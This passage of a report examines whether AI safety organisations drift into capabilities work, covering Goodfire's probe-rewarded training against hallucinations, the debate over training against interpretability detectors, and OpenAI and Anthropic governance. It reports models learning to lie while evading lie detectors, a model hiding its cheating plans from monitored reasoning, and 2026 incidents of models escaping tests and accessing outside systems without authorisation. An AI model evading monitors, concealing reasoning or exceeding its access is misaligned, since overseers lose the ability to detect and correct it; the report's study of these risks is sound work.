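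When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes scored the result, one for retractions and one for corrections. The reward was this score multiplied by the original Gemma's ratings of how readable and relevant the response was, so gibberish that a probe wrongly scored highly would still get a low reward. Training ran for 360 steps.

The finished system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. The researchers divided the reduction into three parts:

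| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims without any help | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions deal with individual false claims | 13 |

Goodfire told investors and customers that it had used reinforcement learning to cut hallucinations by half. The trained model achieves only 10 points of that reduction when run without the probes that monitor it. Before this training, Gemma already achieved a reduction of about 31% when it had the same monitor and could insert corrections. Much of the benefit therefore came from monitoring the model while it wrote, which is closer to an ordinary safety product than Goodfire's claim implies.

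The monitor caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and Gemma dealt properly with only 58% of those. Gemini both supplied the labels and graded the final answers, so the same systematic error could have affected both, although the researchers checked samples by hand. Gemma made about 63 claims per answer before and after training, so the improvement did not come from saying less. Goodfire reported no degradation on standard benchmarks, and most scores hardly moved, but Prasad and colleagues recorded a fall from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

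Developers may find the cost the most interesting result. Prasad and colleagues estimated that scoring the first 300 steps with Gemini would have cost about $344,000, while the probes cost about $3,800. If the same approach works for other qualities that are expensive to check, developers could train for many that they can't currently afford to reward.

### The case against training on a detector

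Many safety researchers think developers should never train a model against the tools they use to inspect it. The commentator thezvi calls this kind of training "the most forbidden technique". Byrnes (2026), *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes an early version of the argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." If a probe flags deceptive thoughts and the developer penalises the model for them, the model might become honest, or it might go on deceiving in a form that the probe misses. The probe would stop flagging thoughts in both cases, so the developer couldn't use it to tell which had happened.

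Goodfire's main defence was to run the reward probes on the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma. The copy read the text that the model in training had written, so changes inside the trained model could not hide anything from the probes. The training software also couldn't trace a probe's calculation backwards to find the change that would fool it most easily. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an early 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath called training backwards through the probe an "extremely bad idea" because it makes the probe almost trivially easy to evade.

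A model can still cheat by writing text that the frozen copy misjudges. Byrnes raised a similar problem in a note on his own proposal. He thinks the standard objection is correct for ordinary language models, but that a system with separate beliefs and desires, which he compares to the human brain, could learn from a detector without directly corrupting it. Even then, if the system happened to deceive without setting off the detector, the reward would teach it to do so again. The same could happen to a model rewarded by a frozen copy.

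Goodfire found no sign in its experiment that the model had learned to evade the probes. After training, the probes selected good corrections just as well when they read the trained model directly, though the researchers tested this on only one training run. According to McGrath, when training went on too long, Gemma began writing nonsense before the probes failed. Prasad and colleagues accept that more training could still lead to evasion.

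FAR.AI, a research organisation, found both outcomes in *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025). It simulated human raters who usually preferred a lie to the truth unless a lie detector had flagged it, and used their preferences to train several Llama 3 models. With one common form of reinforcement learning, models lied more than 85% of the time when the detector caught 60–70% of lies, but less than a quarter of the time when it caught more than 80%. Keeping the model closer to its honest starting point also reduced lying. The models that still lied had almost always learned to evade the detector.

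Incentives may explain the difference between the experiments. FAR.AI's raters rewarded successful lies, whereas Goodfire gave Gemma no separate reward for making things up. Commercial training is more like FAR.AI's version in this respect, because people often like a confident answer and can't always tell that it is wrong. McGrath agreed in the interview that it would be interesting to try Goodfire's method in such a training run.

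The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, described a related problem that OpenAI found with models' written reasoning. When OpenAI penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat on tasks, the cheating declined at first. It later returned, but the model no longer wrote down its plans. A developer who stopped checking too early would have thought the method had worked.

Hallucinations are also a relatively easy case, because researchers can check claims with web search. They have no similar way to check whether a capable model is scheming. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, said he would not currently recommend using these techniques to make a model less deceptive, and McGrath said nobody should yet use them to train a frontier model. Both positions are sensible, but they mean Goodfire's best evidence doesn't yet cover the use that would matter most for safety.

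### Goodfire's answer and the forum defence

McGrath proposes using some interpretability tools for training and keeping different ones for testing. Training tools must use little compute because they run constantly, while a developer could use much more for a thorough inspection before releasing a model. He acknowledges that the tools may share assumptions about how models represent concepts. If so, a model that learned to evade one tool might evade the others too. Goodfire would need to show that an inspector who had no part in the training could still find a fault planted in the model. McGrath said he would want serious exercises of this kind before anyone used the methods on frontier models.

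Goodfire also has a commercial reason to be careful. It sells monitors, and Balsam pointed out that training that made models impossible to monitor would destroy part of what the company offers. But this incentive is strongest for failures that customers can notice. A monitor that no longer detected a rare, well-hidden kind of deception could remain on sale for years.

Another defence comes from *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a forum post by a Google DeepMind employee. It argues that all training optimises an imperfect measure of what people want, so there is no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on a model's internals. Internals might reveal things that behaviour can't, such as whether a model acted well only because it noticed it was being tested. The author thinks it would be a mistake not to find out how well this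 works, but is more worried about methods that keep refitting the probe during training, since these could eventually make a model hard to probe at all.

One commenter replied that inspectors need at least one detector that played no part in training. Behaviour is relatively safe to train on because developers can still check the reasoning and activations behind it. If they train on the activations too, they may have nothing left to check. The commenter also expected developers to adopt any useful method until someone proved that it caused concealment, when developers should have to prove that it doesn't.

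This is a good argument against using the methods in frontier models today, but a weaker one against small experiments, which are the only way to learn when concealment occurs. Selling the methods makes it harder to keep experiments separate from use in frontier models, because a company needs customers before the science is settled. Goodfire has kept some of its methods unpublished, and McGrath gave both safety and commercial reasons for this. Outsiders can't test those methods or tell how much each reason matters.

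### How much of Goodfire's business depends on training

A critic in the forum discussion thought Goodfire planned to sell frontier developers help with training on model internals. The DeepMind researcher thought this would be a bad business because there were only about five potential customers, who would have to adapt any method to their own systems and were unlikely to pay more than about $25 million for something they could rediscover. The researcher thought companies that adapt open models would be better customers, and was fairly sure, after talking to people at Goodfire, that frontier training was not their main plan. McGrath said similar things in another thread.

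The critic was relieved, but another commenter still believed that Goodfire would end up helping with frontier training by default, and could not see how else investors expected to make more than $1.2 billion in future profits. In a related discussion, one participant thought Goodfire's marketing made intentional design look like a core part of its product, while another read McGrath's essay as describing one research direction among several.

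Goodfire's later products support the critics' view that training is important to its business. By May 2026, its website advertised Silico as a "platform for intentional model design". Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes Silico as a workspace for training and debugging models, with an AI agent that plans and runs experiments. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Silico began as an internal tool and costs businesses $1,000 a month per user. Goodfire also sells larger projects, which Balsam said start in the seven figures and include adapting customers' models. Much of that work used conventional training methods at the time.

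The defenders' argument is stronger when it comes to customers. Balsam listed life sciences, financial services, government and other large organisations. The partners Goodfire has named include the Mayo Clinic and Prima Mente, whose model of DNA fragments helped Goodfire find a new class of possible markers for Alzheimer's disease. Making a hospital's diagnostic model more reliable does little to speed up frontier AI. Microsoft, another partner, does develop general models, but Goodfire did not explain in its announcement what the two companies were working on.

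Goodfire's list of research from 2026 is similarly mixed, covering genetics, materials and how models behave when they recognise a safety test. Goodfire still does safety research, but training has become a large part of what it sells. The evidence that it is drifting towards capabilities work is so far only suggestive. Figures for how many people work on safety and on training, and how much frontier developers pay Goodfire, would be better evidence than a mission statement.

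### Mechanize and the people who left Epoch

Staff can also take the skills they developed at an organisation into capabilities work, even if the organisation itself doesn't change. In 2025, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures and forecasts AI progress, to found a company called Mechanize. The company said it would produce simulated workplaces, tests and training data to enable "the full automation of the economy", and it presented faster automation as a benefit. The simulated workplaces would be RL environments, in which AI agents practise ordinary jobs and learn from their scores.

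Epoch's staff had learned a good deal that would be useful for this work. They had studied what AI systems could and couldn't do, and Epoch builds difficult benchmarks, including FrontierMath, which OpenAI funded. When Mechanize launched, one critic asked whether it would have had to pay for access to Epoch's benchmarks, though the question doesn't establish that Mechanize used them. A company would need permission to use a private set of test problems, but its founders can bring what they know about writing such problems to a new company.

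It is debatable whether this counts as a safety organisation abandoning its mission. Epoch received money from donors concerned about AI risk and recruited among people who shared that concern, but its work was to provide evidence that people on every side could use. Jaime Sevilla, a co-founder, said he had started Epoch to learn more about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned. He also said that its staff held a variety of views. Donors who wanted good forecasts may have got them, even if they disliked what some of the forecasters did next.

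Customers don't seem to have led the three founders away from safety either, since the founders had expressed doubts about the standard arguments for AI risk well before they left. A rule against Epoch selling RL environments would have made no difference, because the founders could build them elsewhere. Hiring only people who worry about AI risk might have prevented the departure, but a forecasting organisation that did this would lose some of the disagreement that guards its forecasts against bias.

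Epoch publicly wished Mechanize well, which led some critics to suspect that it approved of the project. But the departure of Mechanize's founders from Epoch does not show that Epoch's own work changed. Non-profit status protects an organisation's assets from its founders and investors, but does not stop employees from using their experience elsewhere.

### What developers would do anyway

Frontier developers have their own interpretability teams and were training models on programming and mathematics before Mechanize existed. If a developer would have worked out one of Goodfire's methods itself six months later, Goodfire's only contribution to its progress is those six months.

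Forum participants disagreed about how hard the work would be to copy. The DeepMind researcher expected that building probes into a frontier developer's training software would be so difficult that only a large benefit would justify it. A commenter thought it would take a few days at most. The researcher then noticed that developers had long used reward models, which score a model's answers, and that these work much like a probe on the last layer of a network. This suggests that Goodfire's idea is close to what developers already do. Another commenter thought developers were short of almost any kind of feedback for reinforcement learning, in which case cheap new rewards could still be useful.

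Prices are a rough guide to how much a supplier's work helps developers. A developer won't normally pay an outside company more than it would cost to do the work itself, including the cost of delay. If frontier developers began paying hundreds of millions of dollars for RL environments or interpretability methods, that would be evidence that the suppliers were adding something substantial. A supplier that tells investors frontier developers will pay a great deal for its work can't easily tell safety researchers that the work makes no difference. But prices don't measure the effect of published research. Goodfire published the details of its hallucination experiment, so any developer can use the method for free.

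The argument that developers would do the work anyway also reduces the credit an organisation can claim for safety. In the earlier example, a product with strong transfer and some help to capabilities had t = 0.6, g = 0.5 and c = 0.2, and the organisation produced 19 units of safety. Suppose developers would have achieved half of the product's effects without it. Then t falls to 0.3 and c to 0.1, and the total drops to 17 units, compared with 20 for an organisation that kept all its staff on research.

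## How OpenAI and Anthropic, founded with safety aims, came to build frontier models

People who expect AI safety companies to become capabilities companies usually point to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both began by arguing that a careful organisation should be among the leaders in AI. Their founders concluded that this required large models, raised money to train them, and sold products to pay for more computing. The two companies now compete to release better models, and at each step their leaders could give a safety reason for going further.

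### OpenAI's route from donations to products

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) argued that human-level AI could do great good or great damage, so it would be important to have "a leading research institution" that put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. It expected that having no financial obligations would help it do this. Its backers, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Amazon Web Services, committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years.

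By March 2019, OpenAI had decided to grow much faster than it had planned. OpenAI (2019) explained that the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power, and that it would need billions of dollars for cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. To raise the money, it created OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company controlled by the non-profit. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit.

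OpenAI tried to protect its mission from these investors. Investors and employees signed agreements that its charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. OpenAI also said that it would focus exclusively on new technology, "not commercial products", and that it hoped to work out how to make a return only after creating safe AGI.

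Four months later, Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's preferred partner for commercialising any technology short of AGI. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that the company had "the option but not the obligation" to license its technology, and that licensing was meant to pay for building AGI. *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019) called the investment petty cash compared with what OpenAI would need.

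OpenAI started selling access to its language models in 2020 and released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google and others hurried to release competing products, and OpenAI then needed better models to keep its customers as well as to pursue AGI. Brockman had said that licensing would pay for building AGI. Hobbhahn later warned safety founders about this kind of arrangement, in which a product subsidises research. At OpenAI, however, much of the subsidised research was capabilities work, so the income moved the company faster towards more powerful models.

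### The 2023 board crisis

In November 2023, the non-profit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

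There is little evidence that this was a victory of profit over safety, though people often describe it that way. The directors did not claim that a product was unsafe. A law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about safety or the pace of development.

The crisis is better evidence about who controlled OpenAI. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, the chief executive, but an AI developer is worth very little without staff or computing power, and Microsoft could offer the staff jobs and the computing power they needed. Many employees also held financial stakes in OpenAI, which it had begun offering in 2019 to attract staff, and they would soon have a chance to sell some of their holdings at a high price. If the board had dismissed Altman over a dangerous model, it would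 have faced the same threat of staff leaving for Microsoft.

### What the foundation kept in 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end its non-profit's control. Not For Private Gain's *November update* describes the plan as an ordinary public benefit corporation and a separate non-profit whose philanthropy had no explicit connection to AI safety. Former employees and outside experts asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, they objected that directors would have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests, and that the attorneys general would lose their power to enforce the mission on the public's behalf. They also questioned whether the new company would honour OpenAI's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that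 was close to AGI.

Investors wanted OpenAI to remove its non-profit controls. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans* cites reports that investors in the two latest funding rounds could reclaim tens of billions of dollars if OpenAI kept those controls past certain deadlines.

In May 2025, OpenAI conceded that its nonprofit would keep control, but it still planned to remove the profit caps. It said the caps had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Anthropic was one of the companies it mentioned. The founders of both companies had wanted a careful organisation among the leaders, and their success helped create the competition that OpenAI gave as a reason for removing this restraint.

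The attorneys general accepted a revised plan in October 2025. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received ordinary shares worth about $130 billion, according to Taylor's *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the powers the foundation kept. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, which is stricter than the usual PBC rule. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model, even one that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, may attend the company's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors.

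The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) shows some of the limits on these powers. The foundation's control depends on a special class of shares, which its board may give up, though the foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control. The agreement also lets most of the foundation's directors sit on the company's board, so they have to supervise decisions they helped to make. It required only Kolter and one other director to serve the foundation alone within a year.

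The mission also lost some of its priority. In 2019, OpenAI had put it ahead of investors' returns in everything the company did. Under the new rules, directors are required to ignore profit only when a decision concerns safety or security. That clearly covers releasing a dangerous model, but it might not cover giving more computing power to a popular product and less to safety researchers.

### Anthropic's route to the frontier

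Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They believed that some safety problems would appear only in large models, so researchers would have to build such models to study those problems. Building large models was therefore part of Anthropic's safety argument from the start.

It is less clear what Anthropic promised about the frontier. In its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, it wrote that it generally didn't publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress. It also wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but initially used it for safety research, and released it only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic did not promise in the essay to stay behind its competitors.

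The stronger version rests on what people recalled after Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024. Several who had spoken to its leaders, including an early investor, remembered an assurance that the company would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a release. They may have remembered correctly, but a listener can mistake an intention for a promise, and "meaningfully" is open to interpretation. Critics who say that Anthropic broke a public commitment not to advance the frontier are claiming more than the documents support.

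Anthropic did stop holding back. Claude 3 Opus, which Epoch AI dates to February 2024, took the lead on the research organisation's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Anthropic's pitch to investors had already suggested that it would compete for the lead. TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that the pitch described a model ten times more capable than the best of the day, at a cost of about $1 billion over 18 months. Anthropic also told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

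Anthropic's revenue then grew from $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $33.2 billion in the same period of 2026, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). Even so, this barely covers its costs. The Tech Portal reports an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

Amazon and Google each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the listing price. They also sell it cloud computing, on which Anthropic plans to spend $110 billion with Amazon and $111 billion with Google. thezvi quotes a report that Anthropic owes this money regardless of how much computing it uses. These bills would stay the same if Anthropic slowed down and its revenue fell.

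### The dropped pledge to pause

In 2023, Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training or delay releases if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, it replaced the policy with a much weaker one. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This condition removes the pledge in a close race, where it would matter most. Suppose two developers are equally advanced and both find that their next model is too dangerous for their safeguards. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have stopped. Under the new one it may continue, because it isn't significantly ahead. If the other developer has adopted the same rule, it may continue too. At most one developer can have a significant lead at any time, so a rule like this never makes everyone pause.

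Dropping the pledge is the clearest sign of drift in Anthropic's history, because the pledge was specific and Anthropic had made it in advance. There is a reasonable argument for the change. If Anthropic stopped and a less careful company took its place, the world might be no safer, and Anthropic would have less influence over what happened next. It may also be better to drop a promise openly than to keep one that the company expects to break. But the argument about competitors was also available in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge and already had several, and by 2026 it had far more revenue to lose.

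### What the restraints have stopped

Anthropic's main formal restraint is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust does not approve models, so trustees who objected to a release would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

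When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, stockholders could already overrule the trustees. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that this would take a large majority, and that the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. The article, written by people who had helped to design the trust, says that Anthropic saw it as "a kind of modest experiment". The employees who can now join the founders in overruling the trust vote through special shares, which thezvi says they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. That gives more say to the employees with less to gain personally, although they still work for the founders.

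The founders' power could eventually pass to the trust. They hold their controlling share through a company, and if fewer than three of the seven founders are in that company for 90 days in a row, the share will expire after a further 450 days, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. thezvi expects this to happen too late to matter, and thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Anthropic has brought in Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, among others, and said when it announced this that the trust provides "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Bernanke's experience is more obviously relevant to AI's economic effects than to whether a model is scheming.

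Anthropic has not disclosed any case of the trust stopping a release, a funding round or a change of policy. Its earlier scaling policy required the board to consult the trust before amending the policy, so the trustees presumably knew about the weaker pledge. They may have agreed with it, or objected and been overruled. The lack of public vetoes is only weak evidence that the trust is ineffective, because managers may avoid proposals they expect trustees to oppose, and outsiders can't see whether they do.

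OpenAI's committee is similarly hard to judge. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain's statement is evidence that OpenAI's staff can stop a release, but the article gives no sign that the foundation's committee had to intervene.

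The attorneys general have the best public record. OpenAI wanted to remove the non-profit's control, and they prevented it.

| Restraint | Power on paper | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's non-profit board | Dismiss the chief executive | Dismissed Altman in 2023; he returned within five days |
| OpenAI's profit caps | Send returns above a limit to the non-profit | OpenAI abolished them in 2025 |
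| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Enforce the non-profit's charitable mission | OpenAI dropped its plan to end non-profit control |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Halt any release | No publicly known use of the power |
| Anthropic's pause pledge | Stop training without adequate safeguards | Anthropic weakened it in February 2026 |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect a majority of directors | No publicly known veto |

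Unlike the others in the table, the attorneys general don't need OpenAI's money, staff or goodwill. They also had a convenient moment to act, since OpenAI needed them not to object before it could restructure. They will find it harder to supervise its ordinary decisions about training and release. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the non-profit control they had preserved "illusory", because there was no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Altman's dismissal is arguably a counterexample, but a weak one because it failed.

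### Do only profit-seekers stay at the frontier?

Some critics think people should have expected these companies to build frontier models. Each generation costs more to train, and only large technology companies and investors can provide the money. These backers expect a return, and can move their funds and computing power elsewhere if they don't get one. A developer that holds back a profitable model earns less, can afford less training next time, and loses researchers to its rivals. After a few generations, only the companies that raised and earned enough money remain at the frontier, whatever their founders believed.

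On this argument, organisations that refuse to compete fall behind and the public stops thinking of them as frontier developers, even if nobody is dishonest or changes their mind about safety. Choosing OpenAI and Anthropic as examples because they build frontier models leaves out the safety organisations that never tried to build them, or tried and dropped out. The two companies' histories are useful evidence about what it takes to stay at the frontier, but they can't be used to estimate how often safety organisations end up there.

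Anthropic has committed to spend $895 billion on purchases and leases. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year, and at that rate it would take about thirteen years to earn what it has committed, even if it had no other costs. It therefore has to grow, and it expects better models to bring in the growth. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's business plan centres on recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI), and the company believes its rivals will beat it otherwise.

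Anthropic also warned investors that this process could produce new models too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. David Hsu, a Wharton School professor, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that "capability could outpace safety".

The argument is less convincing over shorter periods. Competition may decide which developers survive over a decade and still leave their leaders a good deal of freedom in any particular month. At the end of September, Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, and $69.8 billion of its commitments fell due within a year. With no revenue, it could have made those payments and had about $62 billion left for salaries and other costs. The listing then brought in roughly another $79 billion, and public shareholders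 cannot outvote the founders. If Anthropic paused for several months, it might lose customers and its share price might fall, but it would not go out of business.

### Anthropic's defence and the pauses of 2026

Anthropic justifies building frontier models on the assumption that other companies will build them anyway. If so, Anthropic argues, it is better for some of the leading developers to care about safety. Those developers can study the most capable models directly, show their competitors that safeguards are practical, and speak to governments with more authority than an outsider.

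The research part of this case is sound up to a point, because a developer can change how it trains a model and see whether the model becomes safer, which an outside tester usually can't do. But much safety research only requires access to a capable model. Goodfire ran its hallucination experiment on Google's Gemma, and Apollo tests models that other companies have trained. Anthropic may also push its competitors to release models sooner than they otherwise would have, and any harm from that would count against the benefits of its research.

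The events of 2026 are the best test of Anthropic's influence so far. That summer, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing. In August, OpenAI announced it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

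On 12 September, Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". In a passage Moran quotes, he argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong", if developers spent it on alignment. Altman joined the call for a slower pace. Later that month, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after its agents entered government websites without authorisation. It said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

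Amodei would have attracted much less attention if he had run a small research institute, which is some support for the claim that influence requires frontier models. Two companies that compete for customers every week both stopped part of their work, which is evidence against the strongest form of the selection argument. Stopping probably hurt OpenAI. In his reading of the prospectus, thezvi judged that Anthropic once again had the best available model and would keep that lead at least until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

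There are reasons not to read too much into the pauses. Most followed an embarrassing incident, and a company that wants to sell agents to businesses has a commercial reason to stop those agents from breaking into other people's computers. The August pauses lasted only weeks, and OpenAI decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough to resume. A more demanding test would be a long pause, while competitors carried on, over a danger customers could not see, such as signs of scheming in a model otherwise ready to sell.

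Anthropic has given different answers about whether it would slow down alone. According to thezvi, its prospectus treats a slower pace as something the whole industry must adopt, and Anthropic will not slow down by itself. On the day of the listing in November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control. He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." His statement, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, makes no exception for a competitor that is catching up.

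Amodei's statement is stronger than the February policy, and Anthropic could remove the discrepancy by adding the statement to the policy. Until it does, investors and the public have reason to expect different things. I would give more weight to the policy and the prospectus, because a company drafts these more carefully than a message on the day of a record share sale. But the founders control the company, so Amodei's intentions matter too, and his statement makes it more embarrassing to go back on them.

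### Drift or the original plan

Capabilities work, as this report defines it, was a deliberate and central part of both companies early on, although their stated purpose was to make AI go well. OpenAI's goal in 2015 was to "advance digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity, and it wanted to become a leading institution. By 2019, capabilities was one of its three main areas of work, alongside safety and policy. Anthropic's founders wanted large models from the beginning.

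Both companies changed how they expected to pay for their work and the limits they placed on themselves. OpenAI planned to operate without investors, then without products, and later with a limit on profits, but it gave up each plan within a few years. Anthropic first held Claude back from release, then competed for the lead, and later weakened its promise to pause. These are lasting changes in funding and decisions, so they count as drift under this report's definition.

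Changes in wording are much weaker evidence. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the founding press release, in which OpenAI hoped AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The copy now on OpenAI's website omits "safely", but someone may have cut the word to tidy the sentence, without thinking about its meaning.

### Whether small firms face the same pressure

Apollo and Goodfire don't train frontier models, so the strongest pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic doesn't apply to them. They don't need hundreds of billions of dollars of computing power, and a slower company selling monitoring software can miss a generation of chips without being forced out of the market. Apollo turned down some of the money investors offered. A company in this position can stay small, which OpenAI could not do once it had decided to build the largest models.

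Small firms are weaker in other respects. Anthropic's founders have enough votes and cash to ignore their investors for a long time, whereas a start-up with only a year's money may have to accept the next investor's terms. A start-up can also face a smaller version of OpenAI's experience with Microsoft. A customer that provides most of its revenue can change the start-up's plans without owning any shares, and the staff may side with that customer because of the money.

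In the board crisis, OpenAI's directors had a clear majority and the legal right to act, but they lost because the employees sided with the chief executive. Daniel Kokotajlo, who holds Apollo's mission seat, has only one vote of three. If he objected to a profitable product, the outcome would probably depend on whether Apollo's researchers agreed with him and were willing to say so. Shares that tie their wealth to the product would make that harder, as they did at OpenAI.

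## How often organisations with a mission and a business abandon the mission

The histories of OpenAI and Anthropic can't show how often safety organisations turn into capabilities companies. Estimating a rate would require a full list of the safety organisations that started a business, including those that stayed small or closed. Nobody has published such a list, and the one below is incomplete.

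### Eleven AI organisations

The table includes two non-profits, Redwood Research and FAR.AI, that chose to rely mainly on donations and grants. Most of the private companies don't publish accounts, so the income column shows what they sell or who funds them, without amounts. The entries for the smaller companies reflect what they had announced by late 2025, except those for Apollo and Goodfire, which are more recent. "Doubtful" means that the signs of drift (changes in staff, revenue, customers, mission wording and commitments) are mixed or too limited to show whether the organisation has drifted.

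| Organisation | Starting aim | Main income | Trains frontier models or sells inputs to training? | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI that benefits everyone, free of financial obligations | Subscriptions and paid use of its models | Trains them | Yes |
| Anthropic | Safety research on large models | Subscriptions and paid use of its models | Trains them | Yes |
| Safe Superintelligence | Building safe superintelligence, with no other product | Investors' money; no product on sale | Set out to train them; had released none | Doubtful |
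| Goodfire | Understanding models to reduce catastrophic risks | A software platform and custom projects | Sells tools for training | Doubtful |
| Conjecture | Alignment research, supported by products | Software and investors' money | Neither, as far as is known | Doubtful |
| Elicit | Using AI to help people reason well (as part of Ought) | Subscriptions to a research assistant | Neither | Doubtful |
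| Irregular | Testing and securing advanced models | Security evaluations for frontier developers | Its tests resemble training tasks; no known sale of them for training | No clear sign |
| Gray Swan | Protecting AI systems from attack | Attack testing and protective software | Developers can use records of attacks to train models to resist them | No clear sign |
| Apollo Research | Testing models for scheming | Evaluations, Watcher and investors' money | Neither, as far as is known | No clear sign |
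| Redwood Research | Research on reducing risks from advanced AI | Mainly donations | Neither | No clear sign |
| FAR.AI | Research on making AI safe and robust | Mainly donations and grants | Neither | No clear sign |

Safe Superintelligence was a capabilities company from the start, at least in intention. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, founded it the following year with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, and hoped that having no products to sell would shield them from short-term commercial pressure. The company may not keep its promise to release nothing before superintelligence. By late 2025, Sutskever had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually, partly so that people could see what was coming. That is a safety reason, but gradual release would also bring in customers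 sooner.

Elicit's parent, Ought, was a non-profit that studied how people could use AI to work through questions whose answers they couldn't check alone. Ought built Elicit to search and summarise scientific papers, then spun it off as a public benefit corporation in 2023. Elicit still wants users to be able to inspect how it reached an answer, which was central to Ought's research. But a drug company that pays for a faster literature review isn't paying for research on catastrophic risk. An organisation can therefore leave its safety purpose behind by becoming a good software business without becoming a capabilities company, and a count of firms that now train frontier models would miss this.

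Conjecture opened in London in 2022 as a for-profit company and planned from the start to fund alignment research by selling products. One product, Verbalize, was a transcription tool with no obvious connection to alignment, which fits Hobbhahn's warning about products that exist only to subsidise research. Yet Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, went on to campaign for a halt to the most advanced training runs, which a company moving towards building frontier models would be unlikely to want. Whether Conjecture appears to have kept to its mission therefore depends on whether one looks at its products or at Leahy's campaigning.

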